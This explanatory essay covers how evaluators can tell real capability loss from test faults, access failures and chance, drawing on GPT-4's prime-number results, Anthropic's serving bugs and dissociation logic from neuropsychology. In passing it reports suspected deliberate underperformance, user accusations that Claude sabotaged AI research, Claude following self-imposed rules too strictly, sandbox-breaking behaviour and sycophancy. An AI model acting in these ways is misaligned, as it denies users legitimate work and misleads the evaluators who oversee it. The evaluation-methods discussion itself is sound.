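# Interpreting selective capability failures in AI model evaluations

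## What a selective failure is and what can cause it

A selective failure is a pattern of test results in which an AI model does badly on some tests of a capability and well on others. For example, a language model (a neural network that produces text one fragment, or token, at a time) may pick the right answer from four options but fail to write it when given no options. Evaluators see such patterns when they compare two versions of a model, test a model that a developer has compressed or trained to forget something dangerous, or suspect that a model is deliberately underperforming.

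A selective failure has several possible causes. The whole model may have got worse, with its weakest abilities failing first. The model may have lost one piece of knowledge, or it may still have that knowledge but not use it in its answer. The test may also be bad. The cause matters because a developer who mistakes a bad test for a damaged model will try to repair the model instead of the test. Mistaking blocked knowledge for erased knowledge may also lead a developer to release a model that still contains it.

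### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had almost stopped recognising prime numbers. The researchers asked the March and June 2023 versions whether each of the same 500 numbers was prime, and told them to think step by step before answering. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. Over the same period, OpenAI's weaker GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many users already believed that GPT-4 was declining, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. But Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was improving.

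All 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and also tested the models on 500 composite numbers (numbers that have divisors other than 1 and themselves). The March version almost always called these "prime", and the June version almost always called them "composite". On a test made only of primes, models with these habits would score close to 100% and close to zero respectively, whether or not they knew anything about divisibility. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the March transcripts. In one, the model listed every candidate divisor, said that none divided the number, and concluded that it was prime, without doing any division. They judged all four models equally awful at the task and saw no evidence of a lost capability.

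That verdict is slightly too strong. Chen and colleagues added 500 composites of their own in a later version of their paper. On the mixed set, with step-by-step prompting, the March version scored 84.0% and the June version 51.1%. The March version would have scored only 50% if it had answered "prime" every time. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right.

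The most likely reason for the disagreement about the March version is the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30 to block shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues used composites of all kinds, most of which are easy because they have a small factor. By direct count, only about one in twenty composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range Narayanan and Kapoor used, has no factor below 30. So the March version could probably spot small factors but do little else. The June version answered "composite" about 99% of the time, whatever the number.

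The main change was that the June version had largely stopped writing out its working. In the original test, responses averaged 821 characters in March and 4 in June, which is only enough for a one-word answer. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored 59.6% on the mixed set and the June version 51.0%, so most of the March version's lead depended on writing out the steps. Chen and colleagues also had both versions count the "happy" numbers in an interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Between March and June, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with step-by-step prompting but rose slightly without it, from 27.0% to 32.0%. If the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic, accuracy should have fallen in both cases, although 27% may be so close to guessing that it had little room to fall.

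It is unknown whether the June version could still have found small factors if someone had got it to write out the steps. GPT-4 is several generations old, and we can't conclude anything about current models from its trouble with primes. The case is still a useful example of how a one-sided set of questions can make a change in default behavior look like the loss of an ability.

### Real declines with non-specific causes

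Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the opposite problem in 2025. Its users correctly reported a decline that its own tests missed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the model to users.

From 5 August, some requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server in that period. A user sent to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again with the next message, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

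The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The third came from a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. The bug depended on things like which operations ran before it, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

None of this was related to what the models knew, but an evaluator could have mistaken it for the loss of a particular skill, because one stray character can ruin a program while doing much less harm to a multiple-choice answer. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and any wrong token spoils the answer. A one-token answer would then be free of errors 99.9% of the time, and a 500-token program about 61% of the time. Real models do better because they often recover from a mistake, which Anthropic gave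 as part of the reason its evaluations had missed the problem.

A comparable case followed in the spring of 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium.
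- On 26 March it shipped a bug that affected any session left idle for over an hour. From then on the software threw away the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later turned up one with a 3% drop.

Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes a post from Anthropic's developer account: "The models themselves didn't regress". The company had an interest in saying so, but its explanation is specific enough to be believable. If it is right, someone testing the same models through the API, the direct programming interface, would have found nothing wrong. Someone testing them inside Claude Code in late March could have found a decline in sessions resumed after a break, but the bug would not have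 caused one in short, unbroken sessions.

### Probe, capability, representation, reference model

A *probe* is a set of test items meant to measure one capability in one way. Five hundred yes/no questions about primes make one probe, and a request to write out the factors of each number would make another. (Machine-learning papers often use the word for something else, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The name for that device here is *linear readout*.)

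A *capability* is what a model can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does it in response to a particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability from behaviour, which depends heavily on fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows the main training run. They argued that a model's capabilities should stay largely the same while its behaviour drifts, because companies do not repeat the main run for an existing model. This is a sensible starting assumption, but it cannot establish what caused a particular failure.

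A *representation* is a pattern of activity inside the model that carries information in a form that later computation can use. A model may represent that a number is even and still answer "prime". Scores on a probe give only indirect evidence about representations, because much computation lies between a representation and the score.

The *reference model* is the version, or comparable model, against which a failure counts as a loss. Without one, a low score shows only that a model is bad at the probe. Choosing one can be hard when another model answers some of the requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's are stricter for biology and cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*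 (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it concerns biology. An evaluator who compared Fable with Mythos on biology questions might therefore find a clear gap but be measuring Opus 5's answers instead of Fable's.

Versions of a model that share a name can differ in capability. The evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 before release, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a statement that this version "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". METR's results are therefore an imperfect reference for the model that customers use. The Claude Code episode shows that a fair comparison also has to use the same reasoning effort, standing instructions and surrounding software, in addition to the same model weights (the numbers set during training).

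### The rival explanations

*General degradation* is a decline of the whole model that appears first on the probes most sensitive to damage. If it is the cause, scores should fall on every probe by differing amounts, and a probe on an unrelated subject should fall about as far if it is equally sensitive. The server faults of 2025 had this effect on the requests they hit, even though the model's weights were intact. Performance on two tasks can also diverge because the tasks depend to different degrees on one shared resource, a pattern known as a resource artefact.

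*Specific loss* occurs when a model loses particular internal information, or a particular computation, beyond what general degradation predicts. Every probe that depends on what was lost should fail, whatever its wording or answer format, while equally delicate probes that don't depend on it should still succeed. Specific loss is hard to establish because the evidence for it is partly that every attempt to recover the ability has failed, and there may always be an attempt that nobody has made.

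In an *access failure*, the information or computation is still in the model but does not reach the answer under the test conditions. Some change of conditions should therefore restore the score without supplying the answer. The happy-number results suggest an access failure, since the score dropped only where success depended on written working. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) described the whole episode similarly in a talk that October, saying that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability. For the primes, this is hard to reconcile with their own finding that no version of the model could do the task.

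The result on primes fits better with *an ability that was never general*. In such cases, the reference model passed only because the items allowed a shortcut, so it should also fail on new items that rule the shortcut out. The March version of GPT-4 did fail when Narayanan and Kapoor tested it on hard composites. An evaluator who had only the June version's results could not have discovered this.

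*Refusal or deliberate withholding* covers cases in which the model, or the company running it, withholds an answer the model could give. Failures should then depend more on a request's subject or apparent purpose than on its difficulty. Open refusals are visible in the transcripts, though a scoring program may count them as errors. Covert withholding is harder to detect. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic made it less effective on requests about building highly capable AI, using methods such as altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity, and did not notify the user. Anyone testing the model on such requests at that time would have recorded weak answers and no refusals. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this arrangement and notes that Anthropic has since changed it. Anthropic's revised system card (the document that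 accompanies a model's release) now describes a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model.

The last cause is *faulty measurement*, where the items, the scoring or the test software is at fault. Repairing the test, or marking the same responses again by a better rule, should change the result with no change to the model. For example, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifty easy programming problems and sent its answers straight to an automatic judge. The share that passed dropped from 52% in March to 10% in June, but the June version had wrapped its code in formatting marks that the judge could not run. After the extra text was removed, 70% of the June answers passed and the March figure stayed at 52%, so GPT-4 had improved on these problems.

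The same fault can produce a false recovery. On a set of questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the March version had put its answers in a form the test software could not read. GPT-3.5 scored 7.4% on primes in March for a similar reason. It tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the correct conclusion, but it was scored on the first word.

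More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they are hard to tell apart from outside even when the company answers questions. In November 2026, users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus said the company does not degrade answers about AI research when serving them, but did limit some AI research skills when training Fable 5.2. One example he gave was work on kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic on its chips. His reply makes it harder to assume that only behaviour changes between versions, and it leaves open whether the training removed the skill or only blocked it.

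Arbus instead attributed the behaviour that users complained of to overcaution. He said that in long tasks Claude follows rules it has set for itself too strictly. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, he added that the same thing happens with Opus 5.5, which did not have the training change. Comparing against a reference model is the right kind of argument, because if the behaviour appears without the change, the change is not necessary to produce it. The change might still make the behaviour more common, which could be tested by measuring how often it occurs in both models on the same tasks. One of the accusers cited Claude's admissions of having made a mistake, but this is weak evidence because, as the software founder Drew Breunig objected, chatbots nearly always apologise, even after a correct choice.

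### The chance-corrected score

Several of these predictions compare the size of one fall with the size of another. Raw percentages are a poor guide to that, because guessing earns half the marks on a yes/no probe and next to nothing on a probe that asks for a written answer. The *chance-corrected score* puts both on one scale:

c = (a − k) / (a0 − k)

Here a is the model's current accuracy, a0 is the reference model's accuracy on the same probe, and k is the accuracy that guessing would give. A score of 1 means the model does as well as the reference model, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

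The formula crudely assumes that a model knows the answers to a share p of the items and guesses at the rest. Its accuracy is then a = p + (1 − p)k, so p = (a − k)/(1 − k). Dividing p by the same share for the reference model cancels the term 1 − k and leaves c, the fraction of the reference model's knowledge that remains.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 65% on a yes/no probe and from 60% to 40% on a written-answer probe, the drop is larger on the written probe, 20 points against 15. But k is 0.5 for the yes/no probe, so c is 0.15/0.30, or 0.50. For the written probe, k is roughly 0 and c is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. The new model has therefore lost half of the ability measured by the yes/no probe and a third of the ability measured by the written probe. In the crude picture, the reference model could answer 60% of the questions on each probe without guessing, and the new model can answer 30% on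 the first and 40% on the second. An evaluator who compared raw points would wrongly conclude that the ability to write answers had declined more.

For GPT-4 on the mixed set of primes and composites, the score with step-by-step prompting is (51.1 − 50)/(84.0 − 50), or about 0.03, so the June version kept almost none of the March version's above-chance accuracy. Without the step-by-step instruction, the score is about 0.10, but it is much less certain because the March version was less than ten points above chance. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error in the June accuracy is about 1.6 points, which gives the score an uncertainty of roughly 0.16. The score is therefore a poor measure of what a model has lost when the reference version is barely above chance.

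On the original test, which contains only primes, the June version scores (2.4 − 50)/(97.6 − 50) = −1 if k is 0.5. A model that didn't know the answers and guessed evenly would have scored near 0. A score this far below zero is a sign that the model strongly favours one answer, and that preference determines the score when the right answer is always the same. A balanced test avoids this problem because always giving the same answer scores 50%.

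The assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses is also too simple for a model with partial knowledge, which may rule out two of four options and guess between the other two. The correction also does not fix bad grading. For example, c for GPT-4's programming answers is 0.19 if formatting marks count as failure and 1.35 if they do not.

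## What a dissociation between two tasks proves

Chance-corrected scores let an evaluator compare the losses on two probes, but not determine why one is larger. Psychologists who study brain-injured patients have faced the same problem for decades. They call it a *dissociation* when a patient does badly on one task and well on another, and use such patterns to work out which parts make up a healthy mind.

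### From single to double dissociation

Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Suppose a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch. This *single dissociation* does not prove that the temporal lobes serve sight and not touch. As the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pointed out in 1955, sight might only be more vulnerable than touch to damage in that area.

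The philosopher Martin Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010) that Teuber had paid close attention to Karl Lashley's earlier experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a complex maze had serious trouble with it after damage to more than 15% of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, wherever the damage was. In a simpler maze, rats coped even with damage to 50%. A rat that had lost 30% of its cortex would therefore do badly in the complex maze and well in the simpler one, although neither habit had its own area of the brain.

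To solve this, Teuber looked for a second patient, with an injury elsewhere, who could tell things apart by sight but not by touch. If sight were just the more fragile ability, no injury should destroy touch and spare sight. He called the combined pattern a *double dissociation*, in which patient A does normally on task I and badly on task II, while patient B, with an injury in a different place, does the reverse.

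Two patients, HM and KF, show how the argument works. In the standard model of memory in the 1960s, new information had to pass through a short-term store to reach the long-term one. HM could no longer form lasting memories after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. The standard model could explain this. Long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needed plus something else, which HM had lost.

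KF had suffered a severe head injury. When he was given two digits he could recall only the first, yet he learned new material for the long term as well as a healthy person. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard this, he replied that it was theoretically impossible. KF alone was enough to refute the standard model, and psychologists had to accept that information could reach long-term memory without passing through the store that holds spoken digits. Together, KF and a patient with the opposite pattern also rule out the simpler idea that one kind of memory is more fragile than the other.

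Later researchers dropped Teuber's requirement that the injuries be in different places, because they wanted to separate parts of the mind rather than parts of the brain.

### How one resource produces a double dissociation

In 1988 Shallice showed that the double dissociation, as researchers often define it, does not solve Teuber's problem. Suppose that a single system performs both tasks and that damage reduces one resource on which both depend, such as the number of working connections. The two tasks may need the resource to different degrees:

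| Resource left | Score on task I | Score on task II | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | undamaged |
| 70% | 95 | 70 | system A |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | |
| 25% | 10 | 25 | system B |

Performance on task II declines in step with the resource. Performance on task I barely drops under mild damage but collapses under severe damage. System A, with mild damage, is 25 points better at task I than at task II, while system B, with severe damage, is 15 points better at task II than at task I. Many researchers would accept this as a double dissociation, but the systems differ only in how much damage they have. Shallice called such a pattern a *resource artefact*.

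Curves like these also occur in real networks. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), Bullinaria trained a small neural network on regular items, which followed a common rule, and irregular items, which did not. Some items appeared 20 times as often as others during training. When he gradually weakened all the connections, the curves for frequent irregular items and rare regular items crossed, so which group the network handled better depended on the amount of damage.

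A stricter definition requires each patient to score in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. If the normal range starts at 90, patient A could meet this definition by scoring 99 on task I and 88 on task II, and patient B by scoring 60 and 91. But the three-point difference between them on task II could easily be measurement error.

### Why a cross-over rules out a single resource

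In the table, system A beats system B on both tasks. Shallice's remedy was to compare the two systems on each task and require a *cross-over*, in which A beats B on task I, B beats A on task II, and both differences are larger than chance would explain.

A single resource cannot produce a cross-over if neither task improves as the resource shrinks. Let a and b be the amounts of the resource left in A and B, and let f and g be the functions that map this amount to scores on tasks I and II, respectively.

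1. A beats B on task I, so f(a) > f(b).
2. More resource never lowers a score. If a were equal to b or smaller, f(a) could not be greater than f(b). So a > b.
3. Since a > b, g(a) is at least as large as g(b), and B cannot beat A on task II.

For example, if system B had scored 10 on task I and 75 on task II, it would have to have less of the resource than A to explain its score on task I, and more to explain its score on task II.

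The proof applies to true scores, but an evaluator has only estimates. With 500 questions per task and accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about 2.9 points. If the gap on either task is less than about six points, the evidence for a cross-over is therefore weak.

The assumption that neither task improves can also fail. The March and June versions of GPT-4 show an almost perfect cross-over on Narayanan and Kapoor's primes and composites, but only because the model's usual answer changed from "prime" to "composite". The result is not evidence that GPT-4 has a separate module for each kind of number. Before relying on a cross-over, an evaluator should check that the two tasks do not reward opposite answering habits.

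### State-trace analysis and reversed association

In *state-trace analysis*, a researcher compares more than two systems or conditions by plotting each one's score on one task against its score on the other. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) explains that if only one underlying quantity varies between conditions, all the points should lie on a single curve, because each value of that quantity gives one pair of scores. If both scores rise with the quantity, the curve never falls, and no two points can form a cross-over. If two or more quantities vary, the points can spread over an area. Adding a third task lets the researcher distinguish two varying quantities, whose points lie on a surface, from three or more, whose points can fill a volume.

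Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, defined a stronger test than double dissociation. It requires a *reversed association*, which is a relation between scores on two tasks that neither always increases nor always decreases. To show one, a researcher needs one pair of conditions between which both scores change in the same direction and another pair between which they change in opposite directions.

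Suppose a reference model scores 95 on task I and 90 on task II, a second version scores 80 and 60, and a third scores 60 and 75. Both scores fall from the reference model to the second version, but from the second version to the third, the score on task I falls and the score on task II rises. A single quantity couldn't produce the second change if it pushed both scores the same way, or the first change if it pushed them in opposite directions, as GPT-4's tendency to answer "composite" did. A reversed association therefore rules out a single quantity even when the evaluator doesn't know which way each task responds to it, provided that each score only rises or only falls as the quantity increases.

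A reversed association between two tasks does not show that two independent processes are at work. Dunn and Kirsner claimed that it did, but Kadlec and van Rooij gave a counterexample in *Beyond Existence*. Suppose one process has efficiency p, and a second weakens as the first improves, with efficiency −p². A task that depends on their sum has a score of p − p², which rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on another task simply rises with p, the two scores rise together at first and then move in opposite directions. This is a reversed association, although p alone determines both scores. A language model could behave like this if working longer improved its reasoning but left less room for the answer.

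Ashby and Bamber similarly criticize the common practice of looking only for curves that rise or fall throughout. In one well-known model of how people sort objects into categories, a single number sets how they divide attention between two features. On a task that depends on one feature, performance improves steadily as people attend more to it. On a task that depends equally on both, performance improves until they divide attention evenly and then gets worse. Plotting performance on the second task against performance on the first therefore gives a curve that rises and then falls, even though only one number varies.

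Ashby and Bamber also object to using the plot to count mental systems. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, re-examined claims that people have separate systems for different kinds of category learning and found that almost all the plots formed a single curve that rose or fell throughout. Ashby and Bamber reply that a mind with two systems can produce the same result if only one quantity varies between the conditions. If the scores of several versions of a language model lie on one rising curve, general degradation could explain them, but the curve does not show that one mechanism does both tasks.

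### Discriminating power

A cross-over depends only on which system scores higher on each task, but an evaluator often has just one damaged model and wants to know whether it has lost more on one probe than on another. In the 1970s the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman, who studied people with schizophrenia, warned that this comparison can mislead. These patients do worse than healthy people on many tests, and they will show a larger deficit on a test that separates strong from weak performers more sharply, even if the ability it measures is no more impaired than any other.

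Suppose that two probes measure the same ability, with item difficulties on a scale from 0 to 100, and that a model solves every item up to its own level and none above it. Damage lowers the model's level from 80 to 70. Probe X has items spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the model's score on it falls from 80% to 70%. Probe Y has items spread evenly from 60 to 85, so the score falls from 80% to 40%. If guessing earns nothing, the chance-corrected scores after damage are 0.88 of the original on probe X and 0.50 on probe Y. The ability behind probe Y falsely appears to have suffered more, even though the starting scores were equal and the results were corrected for guessing.

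The Chapmans measured a test's *discriminating power* by the variance of its true scores, which is the variance in people's observed scores multiplied by the test's reliability. They recommended matching two tests on this measure in healthy people before using them to compare patients' deficits. A single reference model has no variance, so an evaluator would need several undamaged models of different strengths. If the evaluator chose items so that both probes separated these models equally well, an unequal loss in the damaged model would be better evidence of a specific loss, though a damaged large model may not fail in the same way as an undamaged small one.

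### Cross-overs without separate modules

A cross-over that survives these checks rules out a single declining resource as the explanation, but it does not show that each task has its own module. Much of the evidence on this point comes from connectionist models, small neural networks that psychologists use to imitate human abilities.

Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) used a network that mapped written words to their meanings. One set of connections ran forward from the spelling and produced a rough version of the meaning, and a second set formed a loop that refined it. All the connections took part in reading both concrete and abstract words, but concrete words had more features of meaning and relied more on the loop. Removing 20% of the forward connections from the spelling units severely impaired the reading of abstract words and impaired concrete words less. Removing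 70% of the connections from the meaning units into the loop impaired concrete words more than abstract ones.

Patients show a similar pattern. Bullinaria reports that patient CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while patient PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, so their scores cross over. Plaut's network produced its pattern without separate modules for concrete and abstract words, so the patients' scores alone don't show that the brain has such modules.

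The same can happen in any system with two parts that both tasks use unequally. Suppose that task I loses eight points for every tenth of part M1 destroyed and two points for every tenth of part M2, while task II does the reverse. If both tasks start at 100, destroying half of M1 lowers task I to 60 and task II to 90, and destroying half of M2 lowers task I to 90 and task II to 60. This is a cross-over even though both tasks need both parts. Bullinaria thinks the disagreement over Plaut's result is mostly about whether the two sets of connections should be called "modules". What matters for an evaluator is that the damage to the two systems differed in kind, not only in amount.

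Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, went further and argued that random damage to a network with a single route can produce apparent double dissociations. They explained these as the tails of a bell curve, since a few networks will fail in unusual patterns if a researcher damages enough copies. Plunkett and Bandelow later tested the idea on a larger scale. As Davies describes, they trained a network to form English plurals and past tenses and damaged copies of it 13,720 times, each time removing a random 1% of the connections. In 126 copies, regular verbs kept at least 95% of their original score while irregular verbs fell to half of theirs or less, and the reverse happened in only one copy.

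That one copy forms a double dissociation with each of the 126 others. The copies can be paired in about 94 million ways, so a random pair has about a 1.3 in a million chance of showing a double dissociation. But a researcher who searched all the copies for the most striking pair would be certain to find one. An evaluator runs a similar risk by trying many probes on many versions of a model and reporting only the clearest contrast.

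Bullinaria argues that many such results depend on the small size of the networks. If a few units each contribute a large share of an answer, they act like small modules, so losing one can ruin some items and spare others. In his work with Nick Chater, the apparent double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew, leaving only single dissociations. Avoiding these small-network effects took tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units (the units between input and output) as the task needed. This objection may also apply to Plunkett and Bandelow's network, since losing 1% of its connections could halve the score on a whole class of verbs.

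Bullinaria eventually obtained a cross-over in a network that spread its work widely, but he had to balance two influences carefully. He made irregular items about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, and he compared networks that had lost hidden units with networks that had lost connections. The result doesn't contradict the cross-over proof, because the two kinds of damage affected the two groups of items differently instead of reducing a single common resource at different rates. Comparing a pruned language model, which has lost connections, with one whose weights were rounded to save memory has the same weakness.

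Shallice gave an example of a double dissociation within a continuous system. One patient may have a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of vision and see perfectly at 9 degrees, while another has the opposite problem. The cells involved form a continuous map, and the two injuries affect different places on it, so it makes little sense to say that the brain has one module for seeing at 9 degrees and another for seeing at 15. If a language model stores related facts in a similarly continuous way, damage could remove one group of facts and spare a neighbouring group without any natural boundary between them.

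### Proof and best explanation

Davies accepts that these examples are possible but denies that they undermine neuropsychology. In his view, neuropsychologists, like other scientists, looked for the best explanation of their evidence and never relied on a rule that a double dissociation proves separate modules. The counterexamples are useful because they add serious alternative explanations to consider.

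Davies's history is a little generous. Teuber did write that "conclusive proof" needed a double dissociation, and Shallice complained in 1988 that people had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate systems almost as if they followed logically. But Lawrence Weiskrantz had already pointed out the gap in the logic in 1968, and he later called the argument pragmatic but still valuable. Davies is right that evidence can favour an explanation without proving it.

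He uses Bayes' theorem to show how. The odds of two theories after a finding equal their odds beforehand multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the finding is under one theory than under the other. In an invented example, the chance that two patients show a double dissociation is 0.001 if one system does both tasks and 0.0255 if there are two systems. The finding therefore multiplies the odds in favour of two systems by 25.5. If the one-system theory was 100 times more probable beforehand, it is still about four times more probable afterwards.

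Davies's higher figure assumes an even chance that the two systems occupy different parts of the brain. If they do, patients with injuries in different places have a 10% chance of showing a double dissociation, and patients with injuries in the same place have no chance. Learning that the injuries were in different places therefore raises the likelihood ratio to 50.5, which gives some support to Teuber's original requirement. Researchers can meet that requirement in a language model by choosing which parts to disable.

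How often each pattern occurs is also evidence. In Plunkett and Bandelow's single-route network, one direction of failure was 126 times as common as the other. A system with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs gives no such reason to expect one direction to dominate. A developer could damage many copies of a model at random and count the failures in each direction, which would be far more informative than a single pair of copies with opposite failures.

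### Subtractivity and universality in two versions of a network

Using injured patients to learn how healthy minds work also requires assumptions. *Subtractivity* means that damage can remove or weaken parts of a system but cannot add new ones. *Universality* means that all healthy people have the same arrangement of mental parts, so two patients can provide evidence about one shared system. Researchers can rarely examine a patient's mind as it was before the injury, but an evaluator may have the original version of a damaged network.

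Both assumptions hold if someone prunes a network by setting some of its weights to zero and does not retrain it. Pruning adds no connections and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Unlike two people, two pruned versions of the same network are known to have had exactly the same arrangement of parts before the damage.

Pruning can raise a score by removing connections that suppress answers. For example, it might make a model less likely to refuse certain questions. So before applying the cross-over proof, the evaluator has to check that damage does not improve performance on either task.

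Universality is much less secure for models that developers trained separately. Research on reading illustrates the problem. Some patients who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings, as happens in semantic dementia, still read irregular words aloud correctly, while others do not. One group of researchers explained the difference by proposing that people read through two routes, one of which uses meaning, and differ before injury in how much they rely on each. Davies reports that the psychologist Max Coltheart called this explanation circular and unfalsifiable, because there may be no independent evidence of how a patient read before the injury. With a neural network, a researcher can get that evidence by testing the undamaged version.

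Further training violates subtractivity because it can change any weight and build computations that the original network lacked. The new version is therefore not just the old one with something missing. Treating two further-trained versions as copies of one system damaged in different ways also violates universality. Both started from the same network, but training may have changed how each one does the tasks. The cross-over proof then no longer applies, because it assumes that the same two curves describe both systems.

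For example, suppose a reference model scores 70% on both chemistry and law. One version, after more training on chemistry, scores 85% on chemistry and 69% on law. Another, after more training on law, scores 69% on chemistry and 85% on law. The two versions form a large cross-over, but almost all of it comes from gains, which we can see only by comparing them with the reference model.

Safeguards can break subtractivity without changing the weights, as Claude Fable 5.2's do when they pass a blocked request to another model.

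Developers commonly retrain pruned models to recover lost accuracy. Bullinaria found that relearning after damage usually strengthens an existing dissociation. But when frequency and regularity have opposing effects, relearning can in extreme cases reverse a dissociation or turn a double dissociation into a single one. The failures of a pruned and retrained model may therefore differ from those that pruning caused. To separate the effects of pruning and retraining, an evaluator needs a copy of the model saved between the two steps.

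A recovered score does not prove that training added anything. Patients sometimes regain an ability by using intact parts of the mind in a new way, and Davies points out that this is compatible with subtractivity. A network may likewise learn to answer using a computation it already had.

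## Comparing test results on an unmodified model

Evaluators often receive a finished model with no earlier copy to test it against. If it scores 80% on one probe of a capability and 70% on another, they can't conclude from its answers alone that it has lost anything. The simplest explanation for the difference is chance.

### Sampling error and the number of probes

A probe samples the questions an evaluator could have asked. With 100 independent items, the standard error of a score is 4.0 points at 80% and 4.6 points at 70%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 4.0² + 4.6², or 6.1 points, so a ten-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors. A model equally good at both probes would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Detecting a true ten-point gap four times out of five would take about 290 items per probe.

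Items that share a passage or a template are not independent. If 100 items come from 20 passages with five questions each, and results on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.5, the probe is only as informative as 33 independent items.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of probes grows. If a model with no special weakness is tested on twenty probes, on average one will look abnormal at the 5% level, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the model's true accuracy is 80% on every probe and each probe has 100 items, its lowest score will typically be about 73% and its highest about 87%. Someone who saw only those two scores could easily report a selective failure.

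The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of probes. With twenty probes, a result then counts only if it is about three standard errors from the expected value, so the correction misses many real weaknesses. Rerunning the suspicious probe on new items is often better, because a fluke has only about a 1 in 40 chance of recurring in the same direction.

Automated searches for weaknesses make far more comparisons than this. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into recurring patterns and labels each one with a concept. This produced more than 45,000 concepts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They counted a concept as a gap if the model's average score on the items that evoked it was practically zero. A rare concept can meet that condition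 by luck. If only three items evoke a concept, a model that gets 54% of all items right has about a 10% chance of failing all three. The search rediscovered weaknesses that other researchers had documented, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so it is a reasonable way to find candidates, but each candidate still needs a test on new items.

### Faulty test items

Adding test items does not help if the items are flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model gets the code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes tests it never sees. Three engineers checked each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

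OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, on the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of one particular solution, so other correct solutions failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one problem asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix without a function of that name failed.

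OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble solving, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If those 82 are impossible and the rest are sound, no model can score above about 84% without inside knowledge. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%.

As models improve, faulty problems make up a growing share of their failures. On the same assumption, if a model solved 60% of the sound problems, a third of its failures would be on faulty ones. For a model that solved 95%, the share would be about 80%. If most of the faulty problems came from one algebra library, the results would look like a weakness in algebra. When a strong model fails a cluster of problems, the evaluator should therefore read those problems before theorising about the model.

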